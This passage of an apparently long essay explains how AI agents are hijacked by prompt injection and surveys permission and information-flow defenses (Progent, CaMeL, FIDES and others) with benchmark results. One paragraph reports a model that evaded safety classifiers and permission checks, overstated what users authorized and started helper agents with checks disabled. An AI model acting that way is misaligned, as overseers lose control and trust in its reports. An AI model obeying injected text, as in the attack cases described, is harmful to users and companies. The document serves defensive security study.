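Defenders of the existing model can therefore say, with good evidence, that most of the harm comes from careless permissions. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026) describes how researchers at Zenity Labs attacked AgentCore, Amazon's platform for company agents, by tricking one publicly accessible agent into revealing its temporary cloud credentials. The platform's default role let anyone with those credentials read, change and delete every other agent in the same account and region, so one injected prompt was enough to reach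 all of them. A role limited to the agent's own data would have contained the attack. Fadilpašić's *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (2026) reports a similar weakness in Google's platform, where a single edit permission could expose every agent in a project.

For payments, a simple formula shows what a lower limit can achieve. If fraudsters send *N* hostile emails a year, each has a probability *p* of success, and each success leads to one payment of at most *L*, then:

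expected yearly loss ≤ N × p × L

With 200 emails, a success rate of 2% and the $5,000 limit, the expected loss is at most $20,000 a year. Lowering the limit to $500 would reduce that maximum to $2,000. But the agent could no longer pay Northfield's ordinary $3,200 invoice by itself, and the employee would have to approve most payments, which causes consent fatigue.

A better restriction would rarely block genuine payments. If the agent may pay only accounts already on file, the $4,800 request fails and nearly all normal ones go through. The fraudster then has to get his account number into the file. Suppliers change banks rarely enough that an employee can phone each one that reports a change. The company can do this without a new theory of permissions, by adding the destination account to the attributes that the decision examines. The premise that hostile text leaves those attributes unchanged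 is then false for this fraud, because the text changes the destination account.

Some fraud remains hard to prevent with permissions, even with better identity. A dishonest supplier with an account on file could send an invoice for work it never did, or persuade the agent that handles a company's bills that an old one is still unpaid. Permissions could prevent this only if the company specified in advance which bills were genuine, but checking that is a large part of the agent's job.

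### Where the account number came from

Another way to attack the same premise is to let the decision depend on the origin of the data. Nothing in the definition of context excludes this. The payment system might have the rule:

permit if account.source = supplier file or employee

The fraudster's account number comes from an outside email, so the request fails even if it otherwise matches a genuine one. Unlike a list of approved accounts, a rule about origin could also cover values that change with each task, such as the address the agent sends a report to.

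Zhou and Zhang explain why origin alone isn't enough. A trusted directory can identify a report's approved recipient, but it can't give the agent permission to send that person more than the user agreed to. Similarly, an invoice is a proper source for the amount a supplier is asking for, but not for whether the company should pay it. A useful rule has to specify what each source may influence.

The rule also needs a reliable label showing where the number came from. If the agent supplies that label, a fraudster can instruct it to say the number came from the supplier file. Software outside the model has to track each value from the email to the payment request, which ordinary identity systems do not do. Several newer designs for agents are built around this tracking.

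The sceptical argument therefore shows that an access control system cannot take account of facts it isn't given, and that the agent's identity is only one of the facts it needs. It doesn't show that access control cannot work for agents.

### Revocation and investigation

A separate identity also helps after a bad payment has gone through. Suppose the company discovers the $4,800 fraud at 11:00. If the agent has its own identity, an administrator can disable that identity at once while the employee keeps working, and an investigator can list everything the agent has paid since the email arrived. If the agent had been using the employee's login, the company would have to lock her out too, and the agent's payments would be mixed with hers.

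These benefits begin only when somebody notices the attack. Contestants in Dziemian and colleagues' competition had to hide their attacks from the user. EchoLeak's email included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would at most have seen a broken image. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a related attack, ShadowLeak, in which a hidden message in a Gmail inbox could make ChatGPT's Deep Research feature send private information to an attacker's website. OpenAI's servers made the request, so the data did not pass through the victim's computer, and the victim's company could miss the attack completely when monitoring its own laptops and browsers. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there was no sign of a campaign against real victims.

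### NIST's case and its critics

The strongest practical argument for identity work is that ordinary credential failures have done more documented damage than subtler attacks such as EchoLeak, which had no known victims. The theft of Drift's tokens in 2025 potentially affected more than 700 organisations, and better credential handling could have reduced the damage. A company whose agents share a permanent API key should probably fix that before it worries about subtler attacks.

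The comparison may become less favourable. Injection attacks are newer and easier to miss, and Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools to use them against agents.

In the NIST blog post on agent credentials, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo argue that any solution for agents will build on existing identity standards. Most of the problems they describe are decades old, including shared passwords, permanent keys and access that is broader than anyone needs. They think organisations should first compare their own practice with existing standards, because agents will make every existing gap worse. But they also write that the standards will have to evolve, and that moving to modern authorization does not by itself solve broad access.

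The post drew replies from people who think the foundation is incomplete. David Forbes of Block Vector Technologies responded with "Identity Is Not Authority". He agrees that agents need strong identities, but argues that a system should also establish authority for each consequential action before the agent carries it out, and refuse the action if it can't establish that authority. Another commenter wrote that "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission". Hushmesh, a company that develops its own identity technology, objected that anyone who trusts an outside agent also has to trust the infrastructure, staff and key management of the organisation behind it, and that existing standards leave much of this unverifiable.

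Forbes and NIST are closer than the title suggests, since both call for a check specific to the action. Forbes's rule is stricter about doubtful cases, but it doesn't specify what would establish authority. For the $4,800 payment, the system would have to know that the account belongs to Northfield and that the company owes the money, whether that information is called "authority" or "context."

The critics are right on the narrower question of what a new kind of identity changes. It can set a tighter limit on what an agent may do and keep impostors from using the agent's access. Within that limit, the agent may still do exactly what any other holder of the same permission may do.

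### Harm without an attacker

The same gap exists when nobody is trying to deceive the agent. Suppose the employee tells it to "clear the Northfield balance before Friday". She wants it to get a disputed $4,800 invoice cancelled, but the agent thinks she wants the invoice paid, and pays it. The instruction came from the right person, the account is Northfield's own, and the amount is within the limit. Even a rule about where data comes from would permit the payment, because every fact behind it came from a trusted source.

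The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about agents that satisfy the wording of a goal but defeat its purpose. In their example, an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might switch off security updates because installing them requires a restart. An agent that manages the system probably has permission to switch them off.

*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a real case in which a coding assistant could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read all the variables stored on the computer instead and exposed live passwords. Reading variables is a normal step in programming, and no attacker was involved. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data security products, and its count doesn't include tasks that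 agents completed safely, so it is evidence that the problem exists but not of how common it is.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 gives something closer to a rate. While monitoring the model's use inside the company, Anthropic found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In a few others, the model started helper agents with permission checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored, and the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. In some of them, the model evaded the check itself, which goes beyond misunderstanding the permissions it had been granted. They are a reason to enforce permissions in software that the agent cannot change, and not to rely on the agent's account of what the user allowed.

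The useful controls against honest mistakes are those that work regardless of the cause. A daily limit on the agent's total payments caps the loss from a misunderstanding as well as from fraud. If the company also holds each payment for a day before sending it, the employee has a chance to notice that the agent is about to pay the invoice she wanted cancelled.

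## Permission models built for agents

A payment system could stop the $4,800 fraud if it had a record showing that the account number came from an outside email. Researchers have designed several permission systems that use this kind of information. Some generate a narrow set of rules for each task, while others restrict the order of an agent's actions or track where each piece of data came from.

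### Progent's rules for tool calls

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, place a check between an agent and its tools. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids one tool under stated conditions on its arguments. For the accounts-payable agent, a rule might be:

allow release_payment when supplier = "Northfield Paper" and amount ≤ 5,000

Progent applies the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and blocks any call that no rule covers. By default, it also gives the agent the reason for a blocked call so that the agent can try something else. The check doesn't use a language model.

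Nobody can write such rules by hand for every task, so a language model drafts them from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Those proposals are risky because the new information may come from an attacker. Progent therefore compares the current policy *P* with the proposed policy *P′* using an SMT solver, a program that can prove whether a logical condition always holds. If *A(P)* is the set of tool calls that *P* allows, a change takes effect automatically only if:

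A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other change must be approved by a person or allowed by a setting chosen in advance. This prevents the policy from becoming broader unnoticed, but a change that narrows it can still help an attacker. Suppose the first policy lets the agent pay Northfield without specifying an account. After reading the fraudster's email, the language model might propose limiting payments to the fraudster's account. Progent would apply this change without asking anyone, because it narrows the policy.

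Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office settings, plus attacks hidden in the data the agent reads. With GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the test setup approved every proposed expansion of the agent's permissions. The agent completed about as many tasks as before. On ASB, another benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. GPT-4o is an old model, and the gain is smaller for models that resist attacks better. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rate on AgentDojo fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

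No attack succeeded when a careful reviewer checked the first policy and every expansion. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few requests to read. Real users may be less careful. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts, although nobody knows how many of those prompts users should have refused.

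*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hand-written policies are error-prone and that a malicious tool result could lead Progent to loosen its own rules. In Progent's current version, the solver prevents it from loosening its rules silently, but a person can still approve the change.

Shi and colleagues excluded two travel attacks that steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel. They reason that an attacker who controls the source of information can falsify it, and that a person couldn't detect the falsehood either. A false account number on an ordinary-looking invoice poses much the same problem, so the 1.0% figure is weak evidence about invoice fraud.

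### Conseca and trusted context

Conseca, a Google prototype described in *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), uses a model to write a policy for an agent's tool use and keeps untrusted data away from that model. The model receives the user's request, descriptions of the tools, and any context the developer has marked as trusted, such as email addresses and file names. For each tool, the model decides whether the agent may use it and with which arguments, and adds a human-readable reason. Ordinary software then enforces the policy.

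In one example, Alice asks her agent to respond to urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent send email from Alice to her colleagues if the subject contains "urgent", and forbids it from deleting anything. The subject condition is a weak restriction because the agent writes the subject line and can put "urgent" in any message.

Tsai and Bagdasarian gave an agent 20 tasks involving files and email, and repeated the test five times. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks without a policy, 12.0 with Conseca, and none under a fixed policy that blocked all changes. It completed 12.2 under a fixed policy that banned only deletion, but that policy also let it obey a planted email asking it to forward messages about security flaws. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. The test used only one planted message, so it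 doesn't provide an attack success rate to compare with Progent's.

The exception is important for accounts payable. If the employee asks the agent to pay the invoices in the mailbox, the model that writes the policy can't read those invoices to find out which accounts they list. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge this as a fundamental limit. Keeping untrusted data out of policy writing protects the policy from manipulation but makes it harder to predict which actions the data will require.

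A newer system, PAuth, also derives permissions from the request. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that an OAuth scope covers a kind of action, such as starting a transfer, while PAuth authorizes a particular transfer with its details. In its own tests, which included AgentDojo, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every hostile call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cautions that splitting a request into pieces like this can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may contain requests beyond what the user intended.

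### MiniScope and the smallest set of permissions

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, start from the agent's proposed plan and calculate the least access it needs. They group tools by OAuth scope and treat a scope that covers more tools as more sensitive. In simplified form, MiniScope then solves:

minimise c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ, so that the chosen scopes cover every tool in the plan

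Here *xᵢ* is 1 if MiniScope selects scope *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and *cᵢ* is the cost assigned to that scope. MiniScope prompts the user to approve any scope the agent doesn't yet have, and blocks calls outside the approved scopes.

Zhu and colleagues tested it on invented requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack. When they asked language models to choose the permissions instead, commercial models reached 70% to 83% optimality and open ones 20% to 34%. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the rate at which users had to confirm something ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user.

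These tests measured how much access agents received, not how many attacks succeeded. MiniScope doesn't prevent misuse within a scope, so if one scope covers all payments, an agent with that scope can still pay a fraudster.

A task may also have more than one smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether their answer is unique. The accounts-payable agent might check a price by reading all of Northfield's contracts itself, or by sending one contract to an outside service. Neither permission includes the other, so someone has to decide which risk the company prefers.

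Calculating permissions perfectly can't fix a needlessly intrusive plan, so Zhou and Zhang want agents to compare permissions while choosing between plans. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 language models picked an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

### Rules about sequences of actions

A rule about single calls can't stop the agent from reading Northfield's contract and then emailing the prices to a competitor. Zhou and Zhang describe SEAgent, a form of mandatory access control, in which an administrator sets rules that users cannot waive. SEAgent represents an agent's interactions as a graph and checks it for forbidden patterns. For the invented company, the graph might have an arrow from the contract database to the agent and another from the agent to an email address. The administrator could forbid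 any path from one supplier's contract to another supplier's address.

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a way to derive the permitted order from the request. A language model sees the request, the agent's standing instructions and the full list of tools, but nothing that the agent has read during the task. It lists the tools the task needs, limits their arguments, and specifies which calls must come first. For a payment, the graph might be:

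read invoice → look up contract → release payment

The system would then stop an agent that skipped the contract. But it deliberately doesn't restrict arguments whose values the agent has to look up during the task. The account number is usually one of these, so the fraudster's number would pass as long as the agent made its calls in the right order.

Databricks' Omnigent software uses a cruder rule. It tracks risk over a session and blocks outgoing messages once the agent has read too much sensitive material. The agent has no tool for removing the rule. In a separate post, Databricks describes a sales agent that may email a customer but should attract attention if it emails thousands. The company demonstrates Omnigent against a staged attack, but this doesn't show how often the rule would interrupt ordinary work.

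Rules about sequences also have to detect when an agent repeats itself. Suppose the payment system doesn't respond to a request for $3,200. Ordinary software would resend the request with the same identifier, so the payment system could discard the duplicate. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may instead make a new plan, such as sending two payments of $1,600, neither of which would match the original request.

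### Labels on data

Information-flow control is the practice of labelling data by origin and sensitivity, and restricting what labelled data may influence or reach. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use integrity labels, which record whether data is trustworthy, and confidentiality labels, which record who may read it. When an agent combines two pieces of data, it also has to combine their labels:

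label(x and y together) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

The symbol ⊔ stands for the least restrictive label that keeps the restrictions of both originals. For integrity, the result is untrusted if either input is untrusted, and for confidentiality, only people who may read both inputs may read the result. If the finance employee and the procurement manager may read a contract, and the finance employee and the warehouse clerk may read a delivery record, only the finance employee may read a summary of both.

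This prevents many leaks, but it doesn't stop the clerk from learning the price per box. She is allowed to see both numbers used to calculate it, so the combined label lets her see the result.

### CaMeL step by step

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, combines labels with an earlier design by Simon Willison that divides the work between two language models. A planning model writes the plan and never sees untrusted text. A reading model handles untrusted text and has no tools. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how the parts work together:

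1. The planning model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The program sets out which tools to call, in what order and under what conditions.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from an email or document, the interpreter passes the text to the reading model, which returns the value in a fixed format.
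4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it, and tracks those labels through later steps.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy that examines the call, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies it.

CaMeL's designers call the labels "capabilities", but they are different from the access tokens that Lampson and Hardy wrote about.

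Because CaMeL divides the work, the model that reads an email can't change the program, so an instruction in the email can't add a tool call. The instruction can still change a value that the program uses, such as an account number, so CaMeL also needs the labels.

### The fraudulent invoice under CaMeL

Suppose the finance employee asks the agent to pay Northfield's latest invoice. The planning model might write:

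```
email = get_latest_email(sender="Northfield Paper")
invoice = extract(email, ["amount", "account"])
release_payment(supplier="Northfield Paper",
                account=invoice.account,
                amount=invoice.amount)
```

The latest email is the fraudster's copy of the genuine $4,800 invoice, with his own account number on it. When the program reaches the last step, the interpreter has these values:

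| Value | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Northfield Paper | The employee's request | Trusted |
| $4,800 | The email | Untrusted |
| The account number | The email | Untrusted |

One of the sample rules in *CaMeLoT* forbids sending money if either the recipient or the amount is untrusted. Under that rule this agent could never pay an invoice, because the amount always comes from the invoice. The company needs a more specific policy:

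permit if amount ≤ 5,000, and either the account is trusted or it matches this supplier's account in the supplier file

The agent can read but not change the supplier file, which is the company's register of suppliers and their bank accounts. The fraudster's account number is untrusted and doesn't match the file, so the interpreter blocks the payment. The result is the same whether the email contains a clever instruction or only a false number.

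A better plan would take the account number from the supplier file. The fraudster's number would then have no effect, and Northfield would receive the $4,800 it is owed. The amount would still come from the email, so a dishonest supplier could send the company an inflated invoice. To prevent that, the company would also have to check the amount against the order.

### A genuine change of bank details

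Now suppose Northfield really changes banks and announces it in the email with its next invoice, for $3,200. The new account number comes from an email and doesn't match the supplier file, so the policy blocks this payment too. If the program uses the number in the file instead, it sends the money to an account that Northfield may have closed. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) identifies this as a general limit of checks on tool calls, which can permit an action based on outdated evidence.

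Labels can't distinguish the honest email from the fraudulent one, because both come from outside the company. Someone with the authority has to declare the new number trustworthy, which security researchers call endorsement. The employee can phone Northfield on a number she already has, then ask whoever maintains the supplier file to update it.

For bank accounts, the extra work is modest. If the company has 500 suppliers, 4% of them change banks each year, and each check takes 15 minutes, the employee spends five hours a year on it. Preventing one fraud of $4,800 would probably save several times what those hours cost. The extra work would be much greater for an agent that constantly has to act on new information from strangers, such as one that books whichever restaurant a client suggests.

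### How CaMeL performs

Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. It completed 49, including 6 of the 16 banking tasks. The test included no attacks, so every task the policies blocked was legitimate. Some of the other tasks failed because the planning model wrote programs that didn't do what the user had asked. A stronger model would probably do better on those.

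CaMeLoT, the extension that Nikolaou and colleagues built, checks the whole program before the agent calls any tool. It converts the program into a map of its possible steps, then uses a model checker, a program that searches all the paths through such a map for a violation. For accounts payable, one rule might be:

always (release payment ⇒ contract already looked up)

If a path breaks the rule, the planning model receives that path and can repair the program. CaMeLoT completed 51 of the 97 tasks, about the same as CaMeL. In a simulated security-monitoring job, it caught all seven unsafe plans that Nikolaou and colleagues had written, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This difference was expected, because the researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL cannot easily express. CaMeLoT can't replace CaMeL's checks, because some facts, such as who currently has access to a file, are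 available only while the program runs.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports holes in CaMeL's defences and presents an alternative interpreter with formal proofs about how labels spread. The test of this interpreter was narrower, covering a subset of CaMeL's policies and only the banking tasks from AgentDojo.

Planning everything in advance is also harder when an agent operates a computer through its screen, since it can't know which window or error message will appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for such tasks averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo.

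### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, lets the agent choose each step as it goes, as an ordinary agent does, rather than requiring a complete plan at the start. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the agent's model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or use an isolated model to extract information from it. It can also read the data directly, but its context then becomes untrusted, and the policy can block consequential actions such as payments.

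FIDES can make an exception for very short answers. If the isolated model can answer only yes or no, a policy may let the agent act on the answer because one bit is too small to hold an injected instruction. But one bit is enough for some frauds. If the agent asks whether an invoice has been approved and a fraudster's email says that it has, the answer "yes" releases the money. Zhou and Zhang raise this objection using the example of a draft awaiting approval for release. They argue that the source of an answer also needs the authority to give it.

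On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks switched off, and none with them on. The checks also prevented a lot of legitimate work. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
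| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged equally across the four settings, task completion fell from about 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES. Part of the loss came from GPT-4o, which often handled the variables badly. With the stronger o1 model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%. A better model can't recover the rest, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent.

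The zero also doesn't cover every kind of leak. FIDES tracks data as it moves from one tool call to another, but an outsider may still learn something from which calls the agent makes. If the agent emails a supplier only when a confidential price is above $50, a supplier who knows this rule can tell from receiving the email that the price is above $50. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would rule out too many useful actions.

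### Costs and assumptions

The designs also differ in the extra work they require and in what has to be trustworthy for their guarantees to hold:

| Design | Added cost | What the company must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | Model calls to write and update policies, and approvals for expansions | The user's request, and whoever approves expansions |
| Conseca | A model call to write the policy for each task | The request, the context marked as trusted, and the model that writes the policy |
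| MiniScope | 1% to 6% more delay, and users' confirmations | Users' decisions, and services that do what their specifications say |
| CaMeL | Two models, an interpreter, and policies for each tool | The request, the interpreter, and the labels and policies |
| FIDES | Extra model calls, which add delay that Costa and colleagues did not measure | The request, the descriptions of tools, and the labels and policies |

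Progent and FIDES enforce different things, although Progent seems to offer nearly the same security with a much smaller drop in completed tasks. Progent lets untrusted data influence a call as long as the tool and arguments fit the policy, so it rarely interferes with the agent's work. FIDES can block a call because of where the data came from, which stops more tasks from being completed but also protects against the false account number. A company could use both, with origin checks for payments and simpler rules for tasks such as sorting email.

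To reduce the number of blocked tasks, some researchers give the planner the rules in advance. Zhou and Zhang's Prudentia, for example, uses policies and data labels to guide the plan towards steps that won't need approval. For an invoice, such a planner could learn to take the account number from the supplier file. It can't help when a supplier has really changed banks, because no permitted source has the new number yet.

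### Sending labels to a policy decision point

CaMeL and FIDES run their checks in the software around the agent. An agent that found an old API key could use it to bypass that software, so the payment system should also check the origin of the account number. To do that, the payment system's policy decision point needs to receive the labels.

*SMCP* (2026), a proposal for a more secure version of MCP, adds the data's sensitivity and the chain of delegation to each tool request. The tool forwards both to a policy decision point, which can allow the call and attach conditions. However, the agent supplies this information, so a hijacked agent could give a false origin. Because the interpreter tracks the real origin, it should write and sign the labels instead.

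AuthZEN, an interface from the OpenID Foundation, could carry them. It gives enforcement points a common format for asking any policy decision point about a request. The format has the same four parts as the decision function. For the fraudulent invoice, the question could be:

```
{
  "subject":  { "type": "agent", "id": "accounts-payable-agent" },
  "action":   { "name": "release_payment" },
  "resource": { "type": "payment", "id": "northfield-invoice",
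                "properties": { "amount": 4800 } },
  "context":  { "account_source": "external_email",
                "matches_supplier_file": false }
}
```

The decision point would answer with "decision": false. AuthZEN does not specify what the context contains, so the company would have to ensure that its interpreter and decision point use the label "external_email" in the same way.

NGAC, the graph-based model that NIST is considering for agents, could express the rule by changing permissions in response to an event. When the agent reads an outside email, the system could add a prohibition on payments to new accounts for the rest of that session. This requires less tracking than CaMeL because it marks the whole session instead of each value. It is also less precise, since it would block a payment to a new account even if the employee had typed in the account number herself.

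A restriction can also get lost on the way from one system to another. The interpreter may know that the agent can pay only Northfield's account on file, but if it asks for an access token with the scope "payments:release", the payment system sees only a general permission to pay. It can validate the token perfectly and still accept the wrong account. Zhou and Zhang state the requirement as a condition on the whole chain:

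effects that the credentials and checks allow ⊆ effects that the approved policy allows

Meeting this condition requires an accurate description of what each tool does. A payment tool could start sending the company's invoices to an outside fraud-screening service without any change to its name or arguments.

### What companies can use now

Large cloud providers mostly recommend older controls. Microsoft (2026) warns that agents without managed identities and role-based, least-privilege access can reach data beyond their intended permissions, and that companies are deploying agents faster than they are adapting their authorization models. AWS recommends limiting each agent to the tools it needs, checking calls independently of the agent's judgment, and having a person review high-risk changes. These measures would reduce the damage from a hijacked agent, but they don't require the payment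 system to track where an account number came from.

Of the newer ideas, session-wide rules have reached a commercial product, Omnigent. Code for Progent, CaMeL and FIDES is public, but the published evidence for them comes from benchmarks. Progent is probably the easiest to add to an existing agent. Shi and colleagues connected it to the common frameworks LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK with a few lines of code. They also built a version that runs as a separate proxy and requires no changes to the agent, but it can't check built-in tools that bypass the proxy.

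For invoices, the company doesn't have to wait for any of this, because an ordinary rule can already limit payments to accounts on file.
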